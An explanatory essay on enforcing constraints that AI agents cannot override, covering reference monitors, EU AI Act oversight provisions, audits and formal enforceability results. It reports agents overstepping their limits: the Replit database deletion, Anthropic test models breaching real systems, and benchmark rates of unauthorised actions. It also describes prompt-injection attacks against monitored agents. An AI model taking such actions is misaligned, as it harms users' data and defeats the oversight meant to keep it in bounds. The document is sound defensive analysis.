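# Constraints an AI system cannot override: how to specify, enforce and test them

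## What makes a constraint impossible for the system to override

An operational constraint is a limit on what an AI system may do, whatever goal it is pursuing. A company that lets an AI system buy supplies may cap its spending at €500 a day. A hospital may forbid a records system from deleting anything, and a carmaker may require a driverless car to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front. Engineers can impose such a limit in two ways. They can tell or train the system to respect it, in which case the limit holds only if the system complies. Or they can build controls outside the system that enforce the limit whatever the system does. With these controls, a €10,000 purchase is blocked even if a bug, a misunderstanding or an attacker's trick leads the system to propose it.

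Computer security has worked in the second way for half a century. AI developers adopted this approach recently, after language models (trained networks that produce text) began to serve as agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as calling software tools. By November 2026, *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that schedule maintenance for industrial equipment, described deterministic rules outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence.

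### Propose, check, carry out

Any AI system that takes actions can be described in three stages. The system proposes an action, such as a payment, a database command or a steering angle, then the proposal is checked, and then the action is carried out. Many products skip the check and execute the model's output directly. A check that can allow, block or replace the action is called a gate. With a language model, the gate is often in the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and applies permissions.

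*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt any action, and puts the enforcement layer wholly outside it. Most developers trust their own models more than that. The stricter assumption is useful because a design that works whatever the agent attempts does not depend on assumptions about the model.

A little notation makes this exact. Write *o* for the system's output, *s* for the state of the world at that moment, *P(s)* for the set of actions permitted in that state, and *e(o, s)* for the action that the machinery actually executes. A limit is an **enforced limit** if

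*e(o, s)* ∈ *P(s)* for every output *o* and every state *s*.

Take the €500 cap on a day when the system has already spent €420. *P(s)* then contains every payment up to €80, and also the option of paying nothing. A proposal to pay €60 goes through. For a proposal to pay €200 the gate substitutes a fallback, the safe action it uses when it refuses the proposed one, which here means no payment. In general an exact gate computes

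*e(o, s)* = *o* if *o* ∈ *P(s)*, and *f(s)* otherwise,

where *f(s)* is a fallback that itself belongs to *P(s)*. Both branches land inside *P(s)*, and that is the whole proof. How the developer trained the model, how capable it is and whether somebody has deceived it do not enter into it. The proof does need a fallback to exist, though. Paying nothing is nearly always possible, whereas a car at 120 km/h has no equivalent of doing nothing.

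An **advisory limit** has no such gate, so *e(o, s)* = *o* and the limit holds only when the system's output happens to be in *P(s)*. Even a million such outputs in a row would be evidence about the inputs the system has met so far, and an attacker can choose the next input.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured the difference under prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the agent will read. The paper contrasts guardrails, which make the model less likely to obey the planted text, with a monitor, which limits the actions that can go through. Behind one monitor configuration, 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 12 of 156 against the larger Qwen2.5-7B. All 14 successes were on the same task, a falsification that required only actions the rules allowed. The success rate was six times higher against the larger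 model because it complied with that injection more often, but the set of attacks that could succeed was the same for both. An enforced limit fixes which actions can go through but doesn't prevent bad choices among them, and the proof above holds even if *P(s)* allows too much.

### Five grades of constraint

Some constraints fall between asking a system not to do something and making it impossible. The table shows five ways to impose the same limit, a ban on deleting customer records, on an agent that works with a company's database.

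| Grade | How the ban takes effect | Does it hold for every output? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt tells the agent never to delete records | No |
| Trained disposition | The developer has trained the model to decline deletions | No |
| Learned check | A second trained model reads each command and judges whether it would destroy data | No, but it does not need the agent's cooperation |
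| Exact check | A program parses each command and passes only those that read or add records | Yes, given assumptions |
| Missing ability | The agent works on a copy and has no connection to the original | Yes, given assumptions |

Instructions and trained dispositions are both advisory. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) states that "Prompts are advisory: the model may or may not honor them." Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Training puts the request into the model's weights instead of its prompt. This may well make violations rarer, but it changes nothing downstream of the model, so whatever the model outputs still runs.

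The learned check guarantees only that no command runs unless the second model has approved it. The company wanted no command to delete records, and the check ensures that only as far as the approvals are right. Sometimes no better check is available, and the best grade a limit can reach falls as the limit gets vaguer. Baracaldo, who works at IBM Research, compares a list of forbidden words, which a program can match exactly, with a ban on hateful speech, which needs a trained classifier because nobody can define hateful speech precisely enough. Baracaldo finds no deterministic mechanism at all for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering agreement.

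For missing abilities, *Steerability via constraints* gives the example of coding agents confined to a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own isolated memory and disk) whose network connections pass through a filter. No prompt can give the agent a connection that the filter blocks. The filter is also an exact check from the point of view of whoever runs it, but the classification matters little because both kinds of constraint give an enforced limit.

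Real programs use a mix of these grades. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) classified the constraints that agent programs place on their calls to language models, such as a maximum list length or a fixed set of allowed names. Ordinary code checked 70.5% of the constraints that the programs implemented, and another 7.6% were bound by capability, which corresponds to a missing ability. The study also found 268 constraints, across 27 systems, that existed only as requests in the prompt, although code could have checked all of them.

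### What "cannot" assumes

Even an exact check makes violations impossible only if the checker is intact, reads the true state, and lies on every route to the action.

The spending cap can fail in each of these ways without any error in its logic. If the agent can edit the file that holds the €500 limit, it can change the cap that the checker enforces. If €420 has already been spent and two payments of €80 arrive before the ledger updates, the checker approves both and the total reaches €580. If the agent has the company's credit card number and can type it into a web page, it can make a payment that bypasses the checker.

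A gate always works from an estimate *ŝ*, taken from a ledger or a sensor, rather than the true state *s*. It therefore guarantees that *e(o, s)* ∈ *P(ŝ)*, which enforces the intended limit only if everything permitted under the estimate is also permitted in reality, that is, if *P(ŝ)* ⊆ *P(s)*. Designers can get some protection by shrinking the permitted set. For example, they can require 50 metres of distance where 40 would be enough, so that a sensor error of a few metres does no harm.

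Any claim that a system cannot override a constraint rests on assumptions, which careful papers state. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that checks everything passing in and out of an agent, and calls it tamperproof and small "by the assumptions" of its threat model. It also acknowledges a harder problem, which is that whether an action is authorised often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through. *ConfGuard* tests whether the values an agent proposes are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the equipment, so its verdicts are unreliable if the calibration is wrong.

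The claim that a system "cannot" override a limit is still much better supported when the limit is enforced than when it is only written in a prompt. An enforced limit relies on assumptions about file permissions, network routes and sensors, which engineers know how to inspect. An advisory limit, such as a prompt, relies on an assumption about how a large trained network will respond to every input it ever receives, and nobody knows how to inspect that.

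### The reference monitor

The idea of a checker that the checked program cannot bypass comes from the US Air Force, which around 1970 wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's work on the problem. The panel worried about malicious users who were authorised to run programs on the machine and would write one to seize control of it. Existing operating systems had little defence against them because their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental.

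Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. (One can lay the list out as a matrix, with users and programs as rows, the things they may reach as columns, and rights such as "read" or "write" in the cells. It is an early form of *P(s)*.) The mechanism that does the comparing must meet three requirements:

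1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

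The report applied these to a machine of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would, but this check was not always invoked. Programs had to call on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the confinement suspended. If the supervisor itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already broken into it.

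Anderson's requirements that the mechanism be tamper-proof and always invoked match two of the assumptions behind "cannot", and his third, that it be small, lets anyone confirm the first two. None of the three ensures that the mechanism knows the true state. Anderson assumed that the system identifies every user correctly, that communications are protected and that the hardware works. Assuming the state is known is modest for a computer deciding whether a user may open a file, but determining that state is most of the difficulty for a car estimating distances in fog.

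*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the requirements to today's agents and concludes that rules written in the prompt satisfy none of them. The developer's rule, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart, so other text can displace the rule. Nothing forces the model to consult the rule, and no one can test a large language model completely. Li and colleagues trace the weakness to developers who treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating system designers assume that a running program may be hostile. Anderson made much the same complaint about the designers of 1972.

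A checker outside the model does not automatically meet the requirements either. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes its reference monitor for agent actions as only partly tamper-proof. For the third requirement, the monitor relies on a matcher that checks the form of a command, which an adversary can evade.

### Constraints in European law

The idea of a constraint that an AI system cannot override entered European policy as a kind of human oversight. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence listed four forms of oversight. A person could approve each output before it takes effect, review it afterwards, or monitor the system in operation and switch it off. The fourth form was to impose operational constraints at the design stage, such as requiring a driverless car to stop operating in low visibility, when its sensors may become less reliable,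 or to keep a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. In this form, the oversight happens when someone chooses the limit, and no human is present when the constraint takes effect.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes this idea in Recital 73, one of the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and give its reasons. The recital concerns high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers uses such as recruitment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as safety components of certain products. Oversight measures for these systems should guarantee, "where appropriate", that the system is subject to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. Guaranteeing this effectively requires an enforced limit, although the recital doesn't use that term.

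However, recitals are not binding. In *Criminal proceedings against Gunnar Nilsson, Per Olov Hagelgren and Solweig Arrborn* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that the preamble to a Community act "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Courts do use recitals to work out the purpose of an ambiguous provision.

Article 14, the binding text, does not repeat the phrase about constraints the system cannot override. Its third paragraph requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before sale, when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or do both. A speed limit in a robot's controller would be a built-in measure, and a purchasing cap in the deployer's own payment system would be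 one the deployer puts in place.

The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
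- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of this concerns what people know and may decide. Only the stop procedure clearly requires a mechanism that acts on the system, and making one work in practice is a separate problem. Article 14 does not settle whether an instruction in a prompt counts as a measure "built in" by the provider. The answer seems to be no when the article is read with recital 73, at least where the risk calls for a constraint. But no harmonised technical standard had settled the details when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published its non-binding guide to the article. The guide referred to a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight.

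Unfinished standards are also part of the reason Article 14 does not apply yet. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

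According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems on the market before the 2027 date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the amendment removed machinery from the list of products whose safety components must meet the full set of high-risk rules, and left the rules for AI in machines to further legislation.

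## Finding the limits that rest only on the system's cooperation

Most organisations that run an agent already have a list of things it must not do, but the list doesn't show which limits would hold if the agent ignored them. To find out, someone has to write down every consequential action that the agent's tools, passwords and network connections make possible, such as paying, deleting, publishing or sending. For each action, they ask what would stop it if the agent proposed it now. If the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt or the model's training, the limit is advisory.

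In the notation introduced above, this audit looks for actions *a* with *a* ∉ *P(s)* and *e(a, s)* = *a*. These actions are not permitted, but the machinery would carry them out. An action can meet both conditions even if the agent has never tried it.

Here is part of such an audit for an imaginary agent that handles customer support at a small company.

| Action | What would stop it now | Result |
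|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer's record | A sentence in the prompt; the agent's database account has full rights | Advisory |
| Rewrite a published help article | A sentence in the prompt | Advisory |
| Email confidential information to an outsider | A sentence in the prompt and the model's training | Advisory |
| Draft a rude or flattering reply | A sentence in the prompt and the model's training | Advisory |
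| Refund more than €100 in one payment | The payment service rejects the request | Enforced |
| Contact an outside website | The network is closed, according to the setup notes | Unknown until someone tries it |

General-purpose tools need the most care because a command line, or a browser with saved passwords, gives the agent hundreds of possible actions. The audit should at least name the worst of these actions. If an answer refers to the setup, it also needs a test from the agent's own position, with a harmless target such as a dummy record or a blank web page.

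### Two limits that nothing enforced

In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a live database against its user's instructions. The user, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, and was nine days into an experiment with Replit, whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. According to Tom's Hardware, the deletion came during what he called a "code and action freeze". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that NDTV reproduced, and wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

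It was possible because the freeze existed only as text, while the agent had working access to the production database, which held the company's real data. Baracaldo blames the incident on "Pretty Please" enforcement, and Masad's remedy fits that diagnosis because it replaces an instruction with a lack of access. Replit began automatically separating development databases, where the agent works, from production databases "to prevent this categorically". Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback function and built a planning-only mode, in which users can work with the agent without risk to live code.

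Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a less obvious case in its own testing. Before releasing a model, it measures the model's hacking ability with exercises on simulated networks that should have no connection to the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of these networks were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided them, although the prompts described them as simulations without internet access. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems while working on an exercise. Anthropic later found a fourth.

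The testers believed they had the strongest grade of constraint, a missing ability, but what they had was weaker than an instruction. The prompts described the network as closed but did not tell the model to stay off an open one or specify which systems the exercise covered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The company now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.

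In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But in a later alignment assessment, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, discounting considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow task. Which account is right matters little for the audit, because Anthropic also concluded in the later assessment that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

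### How often agents overstep

Incidents show that advisory limits fail, but not how often. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when only their own restraint holds them back. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in settings such as office work, travel and healthcare. Each task specifies the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and at least one action the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum about it. The agent may read the forum but is not authorised to post there from the user's account.

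The test environment leaves the unauthorised action technically possible, but every task can also be finished in a permitted way, so no agent has to take that action to succeed. After each run, a separate model reads the record and judges whether the agent took the action. In a sample of 100 runs, its verdicts matched a human's in 97.

The study, from October 2026, ran four models in three harnesses at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. There were 24 configurations and 6,864 runs in total. Agents acted without authorisation in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst.

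More effort made almost no difference, with violations in 19.3% of runs at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one. Three of the four models completed about 95% of their tasks, but 19.1% of all completed runs contained a violation, so a user who only checks whether the work got done will not notice. Agents overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm (17.9% of runs) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance.

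Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). They compared 87 pairs of tasks in which one version had malicious pressure, such as a planted command or a forged approval, and the other had ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or an approved procedure that takes more steps than an available shortcut. The difference may arise because developers train models to distrust planted commands, whereas a tedious procedure looks like part of the job. Filtering out hostile text would therefore not prevent agents from overstepping in response to a vague instruction.

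The 19.2% average is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in daily use. Zhang and colleagues started from situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, and they left out any text that would have warned against the unauthorised action. Both choices push the figure up. They also counted only the actions they had listed in advance, which pushes it down. I would put more weight on the range than on the average. Without enforcement, all 24 configurations overstepped in at least one run in ten.

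### What a written limit is worth

AuthorizationBench does not show how agents behave when someone has stated the limit explicitly. Qu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in May 2026 in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using harmless programming requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the last is an old backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding-agent harness, deleted all five when running the model Sonnet 4.6.

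The researchers wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one contained a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. They ran both in Claude Code with three models. Removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6. Written limits therefore reduce out-of-scope actions, at least in scenarios like these, and are worth adding where they are missing.

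However, with only 76 runs, the zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. The benefit also shrank when Qu and colleagues moved to a larger set of 500 scenarios, which varied the wording of the request, the files and the distractions as well as the explicitness of the limit. In these scenarios, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs without any stated boundary and in 11.8% with an explicit note of what was out of scope. With groups of that size, the difference could easily be due to chance. In one run with an explicit note, an agent in another harness deleted a file marked "do not delete", along with a database script that the company needed for legal compliance.

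These rates may be somewhat high. When people re-examined 25 of the runs that the study's automatic rules had flagged, they found 6 defensible. But after a generous correction, the failure rate in the larger set is still substantial, even when the limit is clearly written.

Anthropic's replays of its incidents gave similarly mixed results. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised its actions. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

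Asking the user also seems to help. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. However, the simulated user was always reachable and followed a script that refused every unauthorised proposal, and a busy person can't be expected to be as reliable. The difference may also arise because agents ask more often in runs where they are being careful anyway.

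In the May study, the harness mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, an open-source harness, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower rate in OpenHands to its asking before it continues, but they had switched off its confirmation setting for the tests, so the explanation is doubtful. The same group's follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found out-of-scope actions in 19.5% of 10,000 tests across 20 pairings of harness and model. The harness again accounted for more of the variation than the model did, 56% against 21%, with the rest due to particular pairings. But the harnesses ranked in a different order, as the results for Sonnet 4.6 show.

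| Harness running Sonnet 4.6 | Out-of-scope runs, May study | Out-of-scope runs, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 27.7% | 19.6% |

Part of the reversal comes from the method. The follow-up also counted any file that appeared or disappeared without the user asking for it, added pressures such as an urgent deadline, and steered its runs towards the kinds of scenario that had already caused trouble. The researchers therefore call their figures elicitation rates, which show how often they could provoke the behaviour rather than how often it occurs. AuthorizationBench's findings about the harness differ from those of both studies. Its averages varied less across harnesses (18.1% to 19.7%) than across models (15.4% to 23.7%).

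I don't think these comparisons support any general ranking of harnesses or models. How well an advisory limit holds depends on the combination of model, harness and task, and every update creates a new combination that nobody has measured.

Even a very low rate may be too high. If an agent breaks a limit in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* tasks is

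1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.1%, which is lower than almost every rate measured above, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 tasks is 63%. That is tolerable if the violation is a clumsy sentence in a draft, but not if it means losing the customer database.

### Which limits to enforce first

An audit usually finds more advisory limits than anyone can fix in a week. Auditors can sort them by whether the harm from a violation is reversible and whether someone can state the rule exactly enough for a program to apply it.

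Baracaldo treats the second question as one of two axes. The first axis describes how a limit is defined, from strict, as in a formal access rule, to fuzzy, as in a ban on flattery. The other describes how it is enforced, from hard, where the outcome depends on a deterministic mechanism, to soft, where it depends on a trained model. Strictly defined limits should have hard enforcement, but fuzzy ones can only be enforced softly. An audit should look for strictly defined limits with soft enforcement, because a program could enforce them but the developer has left them to the model's cooperation.

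Between these regions, Baracaldo places systems that break a complicated instruction into small steps, check each step and repeat any that fail. These systems reduce the role of chance but don't remove it.

The axes show what kind of enforcement a limit can have, but how urgently it needs enforcement depends on whether the harm is reversible. The four advisory limits from the support agent's audit differ in both the kind of enforcement they can have and how urgently they need it.

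**Deleting a customer's record.** This limit should come first because the rule is exact and the harm is permanent unless there is a backup the agent cannot reach. (In 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS erased the production database and the backup stored beside it.) The company can remove delete permission from the agent's database account, probably in a few minutes, and have an employee handle the occasional legitimate deletion. The sentence in the prompt can stay. Baracaldo does not object to describing a limit to a model to guide its plans, as long as nobody mistakes the description for enforcement.

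**Rewriting a published help article.** This rule is exact too, since a program can check whether the agent is writing to its drafts folder or to the public site. The harm is mostly reversible because the site keeps old versions, although customers may follow wrong instructions until someone notices. Enforcing the rule takes little work and is worth doing, but it can wait until the database is safe. In the meantime, someone should practise restoring an article and not rely on the agent to say what is recoverable. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he then recovered the data himself.

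Once an outsider has read an email containing confidential information, nobody can recall it. It is also impossible to define "confidential" exactly, and even careful judges disagree in simple cases. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human reviewer considered this a violation, but the model that judged the runs did not.

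The best approach here is to use exact rules wherever possible. Baracaldo's example is private information, where a program can find social security numbers by their pattern and a looser match can catch some of what the pattern misses. Likewise, a program could check that the support agent sends emails only to the address on the customer's own request. The company could also deny the agent any access to its confidential files. Both measures prevent some harmless emails, but they enforce much of the vague limit. The rest needs a learned check or a person's approval. Baracaldo advises against using the same model to guard itself, since the same things can mislead it in both roles.

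**Drafting a rude or flattering reply.** No program can apply a rule against rudeness or flattery exactly, but an employee reads each draft and can rewrite it before it goes out. An instruction in the prompt is probably enough if someone occasionally checks how many drafts need correcting. That would change if the company let the agent send replies by itself, or used the same model as a companion for lonely people. Baracaldo cites cases in which conversations with a language model fed users' delusions until they endangered their own lives or other people's. The rule would be just as vague in those uses, and soft enforcement would still be the best available, but no employee could correct a harmful reply before it was sent.

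## Writing a limit as a rule that can be checked before each action

An audit produces limits in ordinary language, such as "no more than €1,000 in refunds per customer per day". Before a gate can enforce a limit, somebody has to turn it into a rule exact enough for a program to decide whether the next action would break it. This is difficult partly because some limits use vague words. A gate also can't enforce some precise limits, because there is no single action at which the agent breaks them.

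### Violations with a definite moment

Whether an action is allowed often depends on earlier ones. A €300 refund may be allowed in the morning but exceed a refund cap by the afternoon because of other refunds made in between. A rule therefore has to apply to the trace, the sequence of actions carried out so far, together with the action the agent now proposes.

A rule might ban an agent from sending messages after it reads a confidential file. Once the trace contains "read file, send message", the agent has broken the rule, and nothing it does later can change that. A finite trace is a **bad prefix** if every continuation of it breaks the rule. "Read file" alone is not a bad prefix, because the agent may still obey the rule. A rule is a **safety property** if every trace that violates it, even an endless one, begins with a bad prefix. The term has little to do with danger, so a limit of one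 newsletter a week is also a safety property.

This gives the permitted set from the first section an exact definition. If *u* is the trace so far, and *ua* is the same trace with action *a* added, then

*P(u)* = { *a* : *ua* is a good prefix }.

Blocking an action adds nothing to the trace, so a trace that satisfied the safety property before the block still satisfies it afterward. "Do nothing" is therefore a valid fallback for any safety property, as long as doing nothing has no consequences of its own.

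*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that a large class of monitors, those that follow a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes one run at a time, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares different runs. A ban on leaking a secret is one such rule, because a leak means that the output would have been different if the secret had been different. The monitor also has no access to future steps, so it must halt a run that breaks the rule now, even if a later step would have put things right. Finally, it must halt a violating run after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet all three conditions.

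A designer can sometimes get around the result by enforcing a stricter rule. The ban on messages after reading a file is a common substitute for "do not leak the file". It prevents the leak, but it also stops messages that have nothing to do with the file. Schneider points out that the extreme case is a rule that forbids everything, which enforces any limit but makes the system useless.

Halting a program also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for access" is violated at a definite moment, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the limit counted program steps instead of seconds, halting would work. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, later gave exact conditions for enforcing a policy when a monitor can prevent some events and only observe others.

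### Actions that cannot wait

Halting a program is crude, and real monitors can do more. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can also hold actions back and insert new ones. They required a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the behaviour of a program that already complies.

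A monitor that can delay actions can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. It reports to the program that an action has gone through, but stores the action and releases it only when the whole sequence complies with the rule. A database can use this method to make sure nobody sees half a transfer, by holding back the debit from one account until the matching credit is ready and then releasing both. This rule isn't a safety property, because the credit repairs the violation that the debit alone would cause, so a monitor that can only halt couldn't enforce it.

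Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that suit this method renewal properties. An endless run complies with such a rule if and only if it returns to a compliant state infinitely many times. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many rules about transactions.

The method fails when an action must reach the outside world to take effect. A monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program then waits for the reply. Many of an AI agent's most important actions are like this, including payments, messages and calls to other companies' services.

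Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analysed this situation, treating each tool call as irreversible once the gate has let it through. The main theorem concerns gates that never block or alter anything in a compliant run. Such a gate can enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes. (The rule must permit at least one trace, and the theorem takes for granted that the facts the gate consults are true.)

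One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. Before each action, the gate checks whether the trace with that action added would still be a good prefix, and blocks the action if not. It never blocks a compliant run and always blocks a violating one, because a violating run would have to pass through a bad prefix.

For the other half, suppose that the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless trace violates it, although every finite beginning of that trace could still have led to a compliant run. At each step, the gate has the same information as in a compliant run that begins the same way, so it must allow the action or it would disturb that run. It therefore allows every action, and the violation goes through. Ray shows that letting the gate substitute other actions or decide at random does not help.

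The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails this test. A payment without a confirmation is not a bad prefix, since the confirmation may still arrive at any later time. But the gate has to decide at the moment of payment. Blocking the payment disturbs all the runs in which the confirmation would have come, while allowing it sends money that may never be confirmed. Holding the payment until it is confirmed doesn't help if the confirmation is the recipient's receipt, because the recipient won't issue one for money that hasn't been sent.

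Adding a deadline to a rule that requires something to happen doesn't make it enforceable by a gate that checks each action. "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours" is a safety property, because the violation happens when the 24 hours run out, but the gate can't prevent this by blocking an action, since the violation results from time passing.

"No payment before confirmation" passes the test. Any payment without an earlier confirmation completes a bad prefix, so the gate can block it. In practice, the rule should say that a confirmation covers one recipient and one amount, and that a payment uses it up. Otherwise a single confirmation for €20 would allow every later payment. The new rule also means that somebody has to approve each payment in advance instead of acknowledging it afterwards. Whoever owns the process, rather than the programmer who writes the rule, needs to decide whether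 the company can accept that change.

### A refund cap, step by step

Suppose that a customer support agent may refund each customer at most €1,000 a day. The gate keeps a counter *n(k, d)* for every customer *k* and day *d*, starting at zero. When the agent proposes a refund of *v* euros, the gate allows it if

*n(k, d)* + *v* ≤ 1,000,

and then adds *v* to the counter. Here is what happens when the agent proposes refunds of €400, €350 and €300 to the same customer on the same day.

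| Proposed refund | Counter before | Total if paid | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | €0 | €400 | Allow | €400 |
| €350 | €400 | €750 | Allow | €750 |
| €300 | €750 | €1,050 | Block | €750 |

The third refund would complete a bad prefix, since no later action could bring the day's total back under the cap. Blocking it leaves the counter unchanged, so the agent could still refund €250 that day. The rule must also reject negative amounts, because a "refund" of −€500 would lower the counter and allow more refunds.

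Ray uses almost the same rule as a running example and stresses that the day must come from a trusted clock. If the agent filled in the date itself, it could write tomorrow's date on the third request and restart the count from zero. With a trusted clock, nobody needs to reset the counters at midnight, because each day has its own counter.

Even then, the rule permits €1,000 at 23:59 and another €1,000 two minutes later. A cap on the total for any 24-hour period would prevent this, but it is harder to write and analyse because each refund has to drop out of the total after 24 hours.

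The late-ledger fault from the first section can break this cap too. If the requests for €350 and €300 arrive together while the counter is at €400, the gate may check both before counting either. It then computes totals of €750 and €700 and allows both, so the customer receives €1,050 in total. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each decision counts every action already allowed. The gate must therefore check the total and increase the counter in one indivisible step, before it sends the money. If a refund then fails at the bank, the counter will be too high, which at worst blocks a legitimate refund.

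None of this stops a customer with two accounts from collecting €1,000 on each. The program identifies customers only by account number, and the counter for a new number starts at zero. The gate makes no mistake and the trace contains no bad prefix, because the company wrote the limit per account when it wanted a limit per person.

Schneider describes the same gap in the ban on sending messages after reading a file. The formal rule captures the ban only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, some of which may be deep in the system. The company could count refunds by the bank card that receives the money, but then a family with a shared card would share one cap. It could also cap total refunds at, say, €5,000 a day, which limits the damage however many accounts a fraudster opens. Deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person takes judgement that can't be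 written as an exact rule.

### Which counting rules a tool can analyse

A company with dozens of rules will want software to check them for mistakes. One basic test is whether a rule can ever block anything. A rule that no sequence of actions can break gives no protection and may well contain a typing error.

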